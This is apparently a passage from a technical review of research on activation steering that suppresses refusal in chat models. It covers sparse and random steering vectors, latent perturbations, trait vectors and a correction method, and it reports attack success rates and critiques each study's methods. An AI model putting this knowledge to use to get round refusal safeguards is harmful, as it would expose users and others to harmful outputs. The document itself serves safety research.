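Cheng and colleagues conclude that gradient-based selection can remove about 85 per cent of the entries in Gemma, 88 per cent in Qwen and 96 per cent in Llama while keeping most of the effect. They put the limit at about 80 per cent for dropping the smallest entries and about 40 per cent for dropping entries at random.

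Results differed widely between models, which the 40 per cent figure doesn't show. Dropping 84 per cent of the entries at random nearly destroyed the effect in Gemma but left an ASR of 67 per cent in Llama. Dropping 78 per cent at random from one of the trained Llama vectors lowered its ASR by only 9 points. Luck seems to matter too, since the ASR of Llama's difference-in-means vector rose from 28 to 38 per cent when the share of entries dropped at random went from 96 to 99 per cent.

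Cheng and colleagues suggest that randomly dropping dimensions lowers the ASR so little at first because the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many of them. But a random mask that keeps 60 per cent of the entries has about the same first-order effect as the whole vector at 60 per cent strength. If full strength is more than is needed to suppress refusal, the ASR will barely fall in either case. Testing the whole vector at lower strengths would distinguish surplus strength from redundancy. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence about how the signal is distributed.

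At moderate sparsity, with 84 to 88 per cent of the entries removed, keeping the largest entries worked about as well as either gradient rule in Llama and Qwen. Only Gemma clearly benefited from the gradients.

The advantage is much clearer in the most extreme Llama test, which steered only nine dimensions. The nine with the largest gradients gave an ASR of 82.7 per cent, about 5 per cent lower in relative terms than the whole vector's 87.2 per cent. The nine largest entries gave 10.9 per cent and nine random ones 13.1 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for the unsteered model. Size cannot explain this result, because the nine largest entries change the activations at least as much as any other nine, yet they had far less effect than the nine chosen by gradient.

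But those nine entries can only suppress refusal, while the whole vector can also induce it. Llama answered only 3 per cent of harmless instructions when the whole vector was added in the opposite direction, but 95.5 per cent when only the nine entries were used. Inducing refusal may simply take stronger steering than suppressing it, since it also failed earlier than jailbreaking when Cheng and colleagues dropped entries from Llama's vector at random.

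The nine-dimension result is also unusual among the models. Gemma's difference-in-means vector reached only 25 per cent with about 18 entries, and Qwen's reached 43 per cent with about four. Llama's two trained vectors reached 69 and 52 per cent with roughly 12 and 18 entries. Llama 3.2 3B does seem to have a few unusually influential dimensions, but it is too early to expect the same of every model.

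Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the three kinds of vector depend on the same dimensions. The sets of dimensions with the largest gradients overlapped more than expected by chance at every threshold, with p-values of about 10⁻¹⁰ or less over most of the range. Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence for a shared core. The three vectors are not independent, because the researchers produced the compliant answers for training by steering with the difference-in-means vector. The gradients also depend largely on how later layers use the hidden state, and all three vectors acted at the same layer.

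### A vector with no special dimensions

One way to judge how much selection should help is to look at a vector whose entries are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. No dimension is special by construction, but the vector still has large and small entries. If t is a cut-off in standard deviations, the entries beyond ±t make up a share p = 2(1 − Φ(t)) of all entries and hold a share p + 2tφ(t) of the vector's squared length, where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. This calculation does not appear in Cheng and colleagues' paper or the other studies discussed here. It gives the following values.

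| Share of entries kept | Squared length if the largest are kept | Cosine with original, largest kept | Cosine with original, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 95% | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 65% | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 13% | 51% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The cosine between the trimmed vector and the original is the square root of the share of squared length that remains. Keeping the largest 20 per cent of the entries gives a cosine of 0.81, and keeping a random 60 per cent gives 0.77. Cheng and colleagues say that dropping the smallest entries and dropping entries at random start to fail at almost exactly these two points. Both methods may therefore start to fail when about the same share of the squared length remains.

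A stricter check is to compare the ASR after dropping the smallest entries with the ASR after dropping random ones, when both leave the same squared length. If the gradients are also Gaussian and correlate with the vector's entries, the share of the first-order effect that remains after masking equals, on average, the share of squared length that remains. The two ASRs should then be the same.

If Gemma's vector had no special dimensions, dropping the smallest 95 per cent of its entries would leave about 28 per cent of its squared length. The random masks that kept 16 and 47 per cent had ASRs of 7.7 and 60.1 per cent, and a straight line between these points predicts an ASR of 28 per cent, close to the measured 29.4. For the sparsest rows of Llama and Qwen, the same calculation predicts 71 and 62 per cent, against measured values of 75.7 and 69.0. A straight line between two noisy points is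 crude, but most of the difference between the two baselines evidently doesn't depend on special dimensions.

The calculation is less accurate for very small masks. When only the largest 0.6 per cent of the entries in Qwen's vector were kept, about 25, the predicted ASR was 27 per cent but the measured ASR was 50 per cent. Qwen's vector probably has a few entries much larger than a Gaussian would produce.

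The null model also affects how to interpret the comparison by Roh and colleagues. Choosing the largest 13 per cent of the entries of a purely Gaussian vector would keep 51 per cent of its squared length, about four times as much as a random mask of that size. The chosen mask would very likely suppress refusal better than the random one. A gap between chosen and random masks is evidence of special dimensions only if it is larger than the gap expected from a Gaussian vector.

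### Half of the dimensions, almost all of the length

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, interpret a similar finding as evidence that some dimensions are special. They used directional ablation on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2, with 512 harmful test requests and LlamaGuard 3 as judge. For each model's refusal vector, they kept the fewest entries that together held 95 per cent of the squared length. These were 51 to 54 per cent of the dimensions, and ablation with only these entries achieved 97 to 101 per cent of the full vector's attack success rate.

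They argue that refusal therefore lies close to a limited set of coordinate axes, and they relate this to the idea of a privileged basis, in which a model uses individual dimensions for particular features. But a Gaussian vector needs about 55 per cent of its entries to reach the same 95 per cent of squared length, and the measured figures are only slightly lower. Keeping 95 per cent of the squared length also leaves a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original vector, so one would expect nearly the same effect on refusal whatever the individual dimensions represent.

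The rest of Siu and colleagues' curve also looks fairly ordinary. They report that about 10 per cent of the dimensions can retain up to half of the steering effect. For comparison, the largest tenth of a Gaussian vector's entries holds 44 per cent of its squared length. They describe the entries as roughly Gaussian with heavy tails. Using a standard outlier rule, they found between one and eight outliers per model, so a few entries may be special, but the half of the hidden state that the mask keeps is not.

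Their two formulas for the masked edit also disagree. The main text restricts the dimensions that the edit reads:

h′ = h − ((m ⊙ h)·r)r.

The appendix on capability tests restricts the dimensions that it changes:

h′ = h − (h·r)(m ⊙ r).

For h = (5, 2, 1, 3), r = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and a mask that keeps only the first dimension, the first formula gives (1.8, −0.4, 1, 3) and the second gives (0.84, 2, 1, 3). The first formula also changes the second dimension, which is outside the mask. If the main results used the first formula, Siu and colleagues measured refusal in half of the dimensions but edited nearly all of them, so their results would not show the effect of editing only the chosen half.

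### Two controls that change more than the mask

In one of two controls run to show that the choice of dimensions matters, Siu and colleagues kept the smallest entries of the refusal vector instead of the largest. With 46 to 60 per cent of the dimensions, this edit achieved only 1 to 15 per cent of the full edit's ASR. It used about as many dimensions as the main test, but they held just 5 to 10 per cent of the vector's squared length. Keeping the smallest entries of a Gaussian vector would fail in the same way. A fair comparison would need edits of equal length as well as a similar number of dimensions.

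For the other control, Siu and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the refusal vector r, kept the largest entries of Qr, and steered with the result in the model's usual coordinates. The attack success rate fell to between 0.6 and 11.2 per cent of the full edit's. They take this as evidence that the original coordinates are privileged.

But a uniformly random rotation Q turns any fixed vector into a uniformly random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the typical cosine between the refusal direction r and its rotated version Qr is about 0.02, so Qr would likely fail to remove refusal even without a mask. Because the activations stayed in their original coordinates, the control compares the refusal direction with random directions and cannot isolate the effect of the coordinate system.

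A control that does separate it would express the same refusal direction in rotated coordinates, apply the mask there, and rotate the result back:

r′ = Qᵀ(m ⊙ Qr).

A random rotation makes the entries of Qr nearly Gaussian, so the largest 55 per cent would again hold about 95 per cent of the squared length. Keeping only those entries would give an r′ that has a cosine of about 0.97 with r and would almost certainly suppress refusal about as well as the original mask. If so, masking half of the dimensions would work in almost any coordinate system. A smaller mask would be a better test, because a few outliers could then give the model's own coordinates a real advantage.

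### Edits of equal length

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in a study of prompt injection, an attack in which input text tells a model to abandon its assigned role. They set up Qwen3-4B as a company's customer-service agent and gave it 300 queries, some of which told it to ignore its instructions. When the model obeyed such an attack, they moved its hidden state towards the average state from runs in which it had resisted. The flip rate is the share of these runs in which the model then resisted.

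Replacing the whole state at the most effective layer flipped 90.5 per cent of the runs. The researchers then restricted the edit to eight directions found by principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which a set of states varies most. In a version that started from the average obeying state, these eight directions flipped 85.7 per cent of the runs, while eight random directions with the same energy (squared length) flipped 38.1 per cent. These two percentages are consistent with 72 and 32 flips out of 84 runs, a gap of about seven standard errors.

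Edit length cannot explain this gap, so the choice of directions itself matters. However, the test limits the number of directions, not the number of dimensions, since each of the eight directions can use all 2,560 dimensions of the hidden state. It also pushes the model towards resisting an attack instead of answering a harmful request. The test is good evidence that a learned subspace can beat a random one of equal size, but it does not show whether a mask over chosen individual dimensions would beat a random mask.

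The 38.1 per cent for random directions is not negligible either. Part of it may come from starting with an average state instead of each run's own, which removes detail about the particular prompt. Keyword matching decided whether the model had resisted, so some of the flips may also be damaged answers that no longer carried out the attack.

A chosen direction does not always beat a random one of equal length. Wen and colleagues built another set of 600 prompts, in which the attack sat inside retrieved documents on 300 topics. The average resisting state from this set flipped at most 43.3 per cent of the runs, and a random vector of the same length flipped just as many. The researchers attribute this to the variety of topics diluting the average. In a smaller pilot set of such attacks, an average from the direct attacks flipped 95.5 per cent, while the pilot set's own average flipped at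 most 15.9 per cent. The quality of the contrast used to build a steering vector can evidently matter more than the number of directions the vector uses.

### What later layers do with the vector

The gradient g_i summarises everything that later layers do with dimension i. To break this down, Cheng and colleagues traced how the steering vector travels through the model. They treated the model as a network of connections between components and looked for a small set of connections that could carry the steering effect by itself. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections recovered 85 per cent of the effect on L, while random sets twice that size recovered less than 10 per cent.

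The three kinds of steering vector relied on nearly the same connections, with an overlap of about 90 per cent or more, although the vectors' cosine similarities with one another were only 0.10 to 0.42. Vectors can therefore point in rather different directions and still work through the same parts of the model. This fits the first-order formula, in which only the part of a vector that lies along the gradient changes L.

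An attention component computes scores that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and it also determines what information passes between them. When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.8 per cent of its performance on average. Freezing the information instead reduced performance by 64 per cent. Steering against refusal thus seems to change mainly the information that passes between tokens, while leaving the attention scores much the same.

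This helps to explain why a simple sum over dimensions works as well as it does. If the attention scores are held fixed, the steering vector's direct contribution to an attention component is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, apart from a scaling factor. Removing this contribution alone reduced performance by 47 per cent. But removing the vector from the inputs to the feed-forward networks, which are strongly nonlinear, reduced it by 45 per cent.

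Cheng and colleagues also converted the direct contributions into vocabulary scores, and some were readable. One attention component in Gemma favoured words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", although one of the trained Gemma vectors itself favoured only unrelated fragments. The researchers picked their examples by hand from lists of 20 tokens that also contain fragments of code, so the examples illustrate what a component may do without establishing it.

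Siu and colleagues studied which attention and feed-forward components build up the refusal direction before the steered layer. They ablated the direction from each component's output separately and removed components from the edit one at a time, as long as this maintained the attack success rate (ASR). Editing 28 to 48 per cent of the components achieved 88 to 101 per cent of the effect of editing all of them, and in most comparisons it did less damage to general abilities.

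The leftover components usually did little. Editing only them gave 1.6 per cent of the full effect in Gemma and 3.3 per cent in Phi-4-mini, but 17.8 per cent in Mistral and 34.6 per cent in Qwen, which seem to encode refusal more redundantly. The selection was also partly arbitrary, because many of the possible removals were practically tied. When Siu and colleagues broke the ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every version of a model's set, and the rest varied.

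Attention components made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. Feed-forward components contributed less, and some in Qwen counteracted it. More importantly for masks, different components wrote their largest values into different dimensions, with no clear tendency towards those where the refusal vector is large. Siu and colleagues conclude that the vector's sparsity appears only when the contributions are added together. But a sum of many separate contributions also tends towards a Gaussian distribution, which may be why about half of the vector's entries account for 95 per cent of its squared length.

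### When the linear approximation fails

The first-order formula is accurate only for small edits, and an edit strong enough to suppress refusal may not be small. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), which adds vectors to hidden states to simulate jailbreaks for safety training, sets the size of the edit by finding where the linear approximation stops being accurate. The model still refuses if the edit is smaller than this, and produces nonsense if it is much larger. The formula can therefore help rank masks, but it cannot predict the attack success rate.

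The next term in the approximation describes curvature:

ΔL ≈ α Σ g_i v_i + ½α² Σ H_ij v_i v_j.

H_ij measures how much the gradient for dimension i changes as dimension j changes. The second sum covers all pairs of kept dimensions, so each dimension's contribution now depends on which others the mask keeps.

This term shows one way a random mask can do more damage at matched strength. The term grows with α², and a random mask keeps a given pair of different dimensions with probability of about (k/d)², so multiplying α by d/k makes up for the missing pairs. But the mask keeps each single dimension with probability k/d, so the terms in which i = j are on average d/k times as large as in whole-space steering, or 7.7 times for a mask with 13 per cent of the dimensions. The same calculation applies to any other output of the model, including those that keep the text coherent.

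*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* measures how uneven this curvature is. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviours and three layers each, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. The 15 sharpest directions typically held 1 to 5 per cent of the steering vector's squared length. Steering with that part alone pushed the first token of the answer the wrong way for 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the model, behaviour and layer.

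The paper's explanation is that sharp directions have large effects that vary erratically between inputs. Such effects fit a reversal rate near 50 per cent better than the 100 per cent that Llama 3.1 8B showed for refusal at all three layers. A consistent reversal could also come from a negative first-order contribution, like that of the fourth dimension in the toy case. In either case, a part of the vector that contributes negligibly to its length can have a large effect, so a high cosine with the original vector does not guarantee the same behaviour.

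Perplexity also suggests that longer edits don't always do more damage. Cheng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.0 for unsteered Llama 3.2 3B on the Pile, a large collection of general text. The whole difference-in-means vector raised it to 15.8. The version with only nine entries raised it to 20.9, even though removing entries without rescaling can only make a vector shorter. In Gemma and Qwen, the sparsest vectors also produced higher perplexity on this text than the whole ones.

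The entries the mask removed may have partly cancelled the damage from those it kept. Selecting dimensions by gradient may also favour ones that later layers use heavily for many purposes, so changing them disturbs ordinary text as well as refusal. This would resemble the damage from zeroing massive activations. A small mask can therefore suppress refusal efficiently and still damage the text more than the full vector does.

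## Can a random direction break refusal?

Yes, adding a long vector in a random direction makes a chat model answer a few per cent of the harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Unlike a randomly masked refusal vector, a random direction contains almost nothing of the refusal direction, so it cannot work mainly by cancelling that direction. Vectors that researchers built for harmless purposes can also weaken refusal, sometimes far more than random ones do, though some strengthen it.

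### Nearly perpendicular directions

Hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions. In that space, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is close to normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. If the added vector is 0.75 times as long as the hidden state, it typically moves the state along the refusal direction by 0.75 × 0.016, or about 1 per cent of the state's length. Even the best aligned of 1,000 random directions usually has a cosine of only about 0.05, which would move the state by about 4 per cent.

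Moving a hidden state by 1 per cent of its length could cancel the refusal component only if that component were also about 1 per cent of the state's length. A hidden state typically has a component of about that size along any unrelated direction, and ablating a refusal component that small would hardly change the state.

The length of the added vector may matter more than its direction. Llama and Qwen models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before passing it to an attention or feed-forward component. If the added vector is at right angles to the state and 0.75 times as long, the sum is √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as long as the original. Rescaling then shrinks everything in the original state, including the refusal component, to 80 per cent of its size.

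Another possibility is that a random vector can substantially change L, the model's preference for answering over refusing, even when it is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. In the first-order formula, an edit changes L according to how far it lies along the gradient. If the gradient has length G, a random direction of length 1 typically changes L by G/64, up or down. Moving one unit against the refusal direction changes L by G times the cosine between that movement and the gradient. If this cosine is 0.1, the refusal direction is only 6.4 times as effective as a typical random direction. A random vector 6.4 times as long would then typically have as large an effect, though half the time it would lower L. Because the gradient depends on the request, a given random vector would probably work on some requests and fail on others.

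### One thousand random directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested 1,000 random directions on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They added the same vector at a single layer to every ordinary token of the request and the answer. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether each answer was harmful. It had to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, so broken text should not have inflated the number of harmful answers.

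In the February 2026 version of the study, random steering raised compliance from 0 per cent to an average of 4.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. Korznikov and colleagues give the overall range as 1 to 13 per cent, but 13 per cent seems to be the rate for one category of request, not a model's average. To check the judge, they had people review 100 Llama answers it had marked as harmful, one for each request, and six turned out to be safe. They did not check the answers marked as safe in the same way, so the averages are probably too low rather than too high.

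The first version of the study reported rates of 2 to 27 per cent, but the 27 per cent was again for a single category, requests about malware, in Llama 3 8B. That model averaged 17 per cent over all requests, and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 10 per cent. These tests used vectors 1.5 to 2 times as long as the average hidden state, while the later tests used vectors at most 0.75 times as long. Adding a perpendicular vector twice as long as the hidden state and then rescaling shrinks the original components to 45 per cent of their size. The lower rates from the later tests are better evidence about moderate perturbations, so they are the ones to quote.

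Stronger steering does not always produce more compliance. In the first version, Korznikov and colleagues varied the steering strength on a single harmful request. Compliance in Falcon3 7B peaked at 4 per cent, with a vector as long as the average hidden state. Llama 3 8B reached 8 per cent only at twice that relative length, the highest strength they tried. Very strong steering damages the text, and the judge then counts the answer as safe.

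In Llama 3 8B, random vectors worked best near the middle of the network and much less well in the later layers. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the middle layers form abstract concepts and determine whether the model refuses. This is plausible, but a vector added late also has fewer layers left to affect, which could produce the same pattern even if refusal were not concentrated in any part of the network.

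### A low average and many broken requests

Of the 1,000 random vectors, 387 broke refusal on at least five of the 100 requests in Llama 3.1 8B, and 313 did so in Qwen2.5 7B. These counts are compatible with average success rates of about 4 per cent, because Llama's average of 4.6 per cent amounts to 4.6 requests per vector. If every vector had an independent 4.6 per cent chance on each request, about 49 per cent of the vectors would break refusal on five or more. For Qwen's average of 3.8 per cent, the figure would be 33 per cent.

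The counts therefore mostly follow from the averages. Qwen's 31 per cent is about what equally effective vectors would produce. Llama's 39 per cent is well below the 49 per cent expected on the same assumption, so its successes are concentrated in fewer vectors. Even when the average rate is low, the most effective vector in a large set can break far more requests than average. If 90 vectors broke three of 100 requests each and ten broke 19 each, the average would still be 4.6 per cent.

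The effect also varies with the type of request. In the first version, Llama 3 8B complied with 27 per cent of malware requests under random steering but only 6 per cent of requests for harmful expert advice. The model presumably refuses some requests by a narrow margin, so many different disturbances can make it comply.

A vector that breaks one request usually fails on another. Korznikov and colleagues found that a vector that had broken a request in one category was rarely much more likely than the average vector to break a random request in a second category. If all the successful vectors worked by suppressing a single refusal direction, they should succeed on many of the same requests. But successful random vectors can be combined into one that works on a much wider range of requests, which suggests that they share a weak component.

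### Features with harmless names

Researchers who want to steer towards a recognisable concept often take their vectors from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions, chosen from a very large collection. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a single topic or style, and a researcher can add one to make the model write more about that topic.

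Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) published by Goodfire. On a single harmful request, the features raised compliance by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random directions did under the same conditions. Some of the most effective features had harmless labels, such as "brand identity".

The features' advantage over random directions is less clear on the full set of requests. In the February version, 353 of the 1,000 features broke refusal on at least five requests, slightly fewer than the 387 random vectors that did so in the same model. (One caption gives 668 features, the count from the first version.) The counts are not strictly comparable because the features and random vectors acted at different layers, but they give little reason to think that a meaningful feature is much more dangerous than a random vector of the same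 length. Meaningful features are worrying mainly because people actually use them, and a harmless label does not make a feature safe.

The seven features that broke refusal on the most requests barely overlap with the refusal direction. Their cosines with it are between −0.022 and 0.024, about what one would expect from random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the features interfere with refusal in some nonlinear way. They may be right, but the cosines rule out only direct cancellation. A feature could be perpendicular to the refusal direction and still lie along the gradient for a particular request.

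All five answers that Korznikov and colleagues print for the "brand identity" feature open with the word "Note" and a disclaimer, then comply. Refusals normally open with "I", so these examples hint that changing the first word could sometimes be enough to prevent a refusal, whatever the steering direction represents. Five selected answers can't establish this, and the feature may simply favour answers that begin with a note.

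### Noise and optimised perturbations

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report much higher rates in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They tested 12 open models on 100 AdvBench requests, adding random noise at each layer in turn. They report the share of requests that succeeded at at least one layer and the success rate at the single best layer. They then replaced the noise with a perturbation computed from the gradient for a compliant opening sentence. The table gives the results in per cent for two chat models and their base models.

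| Model | Any layer, noise | Any layer, optimised | Best layer, noise | Best layer, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 96 | 100 | 55 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 89 | 100 | 45 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 99 | 99 | 69 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 96 | 99 | 41 | 82 |

The "any layer" rates are inflated because each request has a chance to succeed at every layer. If noise succeeded independently 10 per cent of the time at each of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers, 95 per cent of requests would succeed at least once. In practice, the same requests tend to succeed at different layers, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. The best-layer rates are easier to interpret, although choosing the highest of 28 or 32 results inflates them too.

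Gu and colleagues misleadingly describe the perturbations as small. They rescale the noise so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as those of the hidden state, which makes the added vector exactly as long as the hidden state. If the two are at right angles, adding the noise turns the hidden state by 45 degrees.

Their rates also depend on a less reliable judge model, QwQ-32B, which was right on 79 of 100 answers that people had labelled. The chat models' success rates without noise were very low, so the judge evidently mistakes few ordinary refusals for harmful answers, but it may make more mistakes on odd, half-compliant answers from perturbed models. Together, the judge's unreliability, the different requests, the longer vectors and the choice of the best layer rule out a direct comparison between the 41 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and the 4.6 per cent in *The Rogue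 Scalpel*.

The comparison between noise and optimised perturbations is more informative, because both are rescaled to the same length. At the best layer, optimisation raised the success rate by 29 points in the Qwen chat model and by 41 points in the Llama chat model, so direction matters even when the perturbation is very long. The printed formula is puzzling, because it adds the gradient of the loss on the compliant sentence, which to first order should make that sentence less likely. Either the sign is a misprint or the step is so long that the gradient no longer predicts its effect.

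The best-layer rate also varied with the draw of noise. For the Llama chat model, it was 42, 56 and 65 per cent with three random seeds. The gap between the lowest and highest is about three standard errors for samples of 100 requests, so sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it. The any-layer rate varied less, from 92 to 98 per cent, because it was already close to 100 per cent.

Gu and colleagues, who also use such perturbations to train models to resist them, argue that safety training is shallow because it changes what a model writes without making its hidden states robust. As evidence, they show that noise makes the model's original refusals less likely. But almost any noise that disturbs the model would make its original answer less likely, so the experiment confirms that refusal is fragile without showing that it is more fragile than other learned behaviour. A more telling test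 would measure how often the same noise turns correct answers to harmless questions into wrong ones.

### Vectors that change a trait

Vectors that change a model's personality or opinions are a more realistic concern than random vectors, which nobody would deploy because they have no purpose. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how such vectors affect refusal in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. For each trait, they used multiple-choice questions and subtracted the mean hidden state for one answer letter from the mean for the other.

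The effect of steering on the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from an increase of 57 percentage points to a decrease of 50. For plain harmful requests, the change was mostly below 15 points. The large changes occurred when Li and colleagues combined steering with a simple jailbreak template, which either forbids the usual refusal phrases or dictates how the answer must begin. Their leading example is an exception, in which steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness without a template raised the ASR from 4 to 42 per cent. That result is extreme even for this model, whose average change without a template was only 3.3 points over all traits and strengths.

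Some of the effects were what one would expect from the traits. For example, steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models more willing to comply. Others were not, such as the increase in refusals from a vector for coordinating with other AI systems.

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction. For each model, they correlated each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with the slope of the ASR as steering strength rose. In five of the six models, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors that pointed towards refusal reliably lowered the ASR and vectors that pointed away raised it. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no relationship. These figures come from the jailbreak template with the clearest effect, and judging by the reported p-values, each correlation used only about nine vectors.

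Results on harmless requests support the same account. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, reduced the number of harmless requests the model wrongly refused. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, sharply increased wrongful refusals. General damage to the model would be unlikely to reduce wrongful refusals with one vector and increase them with the other.

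A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction r is an excellent predictor of its effect on the ASR, but its component along r causes only a small part of that effect. Li and colleagues applied directional ablation to the steering vectors themselves, removing each one's component along r. If that component caused the whole effect, the trimmed vectors would leave the ASR unchanged, but the average change shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. With one of the templates, for instance, it went from 20.6 to 17.4 points in Qwen2.5 14B.

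These findings are compatible if r is one of several related directions that affect refusal. A vector that points away from r may then tend to point away from the others too, so its cosine with r predicts the total effect. Removing r, however, leaves the others in place. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may recreate the removed component.

### Removing the side effect

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, August 2026) reported a better correction. Its method, CAST, searches for a direction to remove from the steering vector instead of assuming that it should be the refusal direction. Removing the direction must restore refusal of harmful requests, keep the model's output close to what the original vector produces on prompts about the trait, and not increase refusals of harmless requests.

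They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions, six of which used a jailbreak attack. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
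| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

CAST removed almost all of the added risk on average, and the trait vectors kept 88 to 113 per cent of their intended effect. CAST also worked against three kinds of attack not used in the search. On difficult harmless requests, it raised wrongful refusals by at most about 4 points compared with the original vector. The worst individual results also improved. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering had raised the highest ASR by 20 points, from 43.5 to 63.5 per cent, and CAST lowered it to 29.5 per cent. The study's text incorrectly gives this rise as more than 63 per cent.

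Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. The low rates show that the correction works, but they are weaker evidence of separability, because subtracting a component can also add something new. For example, in two dimensions where the second stands for refusal, the steering vector (1, 0) has no refusal component. Removing its component along (0.28, −0.96) gives approximately (0.92, 0.27), which keeps most of the original vector but also pushes towards refusal.

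Something like this may have happened in the Qwen models, which became safer with steering than without it. The search objective rewards this outcome. It cannot be the full explanation, however, because reversing the sign of the steering strength would turn a push towards refusal into a push away from it, yet Qwen2.5 7B refused more jailbreak attempts than usual with either sign.

### Overlap or general disruption?

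Reversing the sign of a steering vector helps separate the two explanations. If a vector weakens refusal because it overlaps with directions that control refusal, the opposite vector should strengthen refusal. If it works by disrupting the model generally, both signs should weaken refusal. Li and Kasneci report the change in ASR for both signs, which the table below splits into the part that reverses with the sign (half the difference between the two changes) and the part that does not (their average). Figures are in percentage points. AutoDAN is an automated search for effective jailbreak prompts.

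| Model | Attack | Change at α = −1.5 | Change at α = +1.5 | Reverses | Does not reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Template against refusal phrases | −17.0 | +27.3 | 22 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AutoDAN | −17.1 | +19.6 | 18 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Template against refusal phrases | +13.2 | +36.7 | 12 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoDAN | +23.6 | +29.9 | 3 | 27 |

Nearly all of the effect reverses in Qwen, as overlap predicts, but most of it does not in Llama. Llama's ASR is close to zero without steering, so it can barely fall, which hides some of the reversal. But this can't explain the rises of 13 and 24 points at negative strengths. Because the figures are averages over three traits, opposite effects from different traits could in principle produce the same pattern. That seems unlikely, since positive steering lowered wrongful refusals on difficult harmless requests for all three.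 General disruption, or at least some effect that is not linear in the steering vector, probably causes much of the risk in Llama.

For random vectors, the most likely explanation is that both effects matter: adding a long vector weakens everything in the hidden state, including the signal to refuse, and the vector's chance alignment with the gradient for a particular request then determines whether the model answers it. Dilution alone would give every random direction of the same length roughly the same effect on a given request, but some succeed where most fail. If success depended only on overlap with a single refusal direction, the successful vectors should break many of the same requests, and mostly they don't.

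It would be easy to test how much chance alignment and dilution each contribute by running the 1,000 random vectors again with the opposite sign. If chance alignment decides the outcome, a vector that breaks the refusal of a request should almost never do so when reversed. If dilution is enough, the reversed vector should succeed about as often as the original.

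## How many directions does refusal occupy?

Removing one direction is usually enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests in chat models that answer straight away. But researchers have found several directions that each suppress refusal when removed alone, so refusal isn't confined to one direction. In some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, removing one direction barely worked and removing five worked much better. The studies disagree partly because some count how many directions an edit has to remove, while others count how many directions would each suppress refusal if removed alone.

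### Removing several directions at once

To remove a subspace of rank k, which has k independent directions, one first finds k orthonormal vectors that span it, meaning vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. With these as the columns of a matrix U, the edit is

h′ = h − UUᵀh.

Uᵀh contains the hidden state's k components in the subspace, and multiplying by U turns them back into a vector to subtract from h. With k = 1, this is ordinary directional ablation.

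The directions need to be at right angles because the edit would otherwise subtract any overlap twice. For example, the directions r = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and q = (1, 0, 0, 0) overlap heavily. For a toy hidden state h = (5, 2, 1, 3), subtracting the components along r and q separately leaves (−4.16, −1.12, 1, 3). The correct result is (0, 0, 1, 3), because r and q span the first two dimensions.

Edits that change the same number of entries can differ in rank. Adding a steering vector through a mask of ten dimensions always changes the ten entries in the same proportions, so the edit has rank 1. Setting the same entries to zero has rank 10, because the ten changes can vary independently.

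### Monotonicity and saturation

Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest rank that gives reliable control over it, both when one adds directions and when one ablates them. If S(k) is the share of answers on which an edit with k directions succeeds, a behaviour has dimension t when

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t.

The success rate must not fall as directions are added (monotonicity), and it must eventually level off (saturation). For example, if edits with one, two, three and five directions succeeded on 60, 80, 95 and 95 per cent of answers, the dimension would be three.

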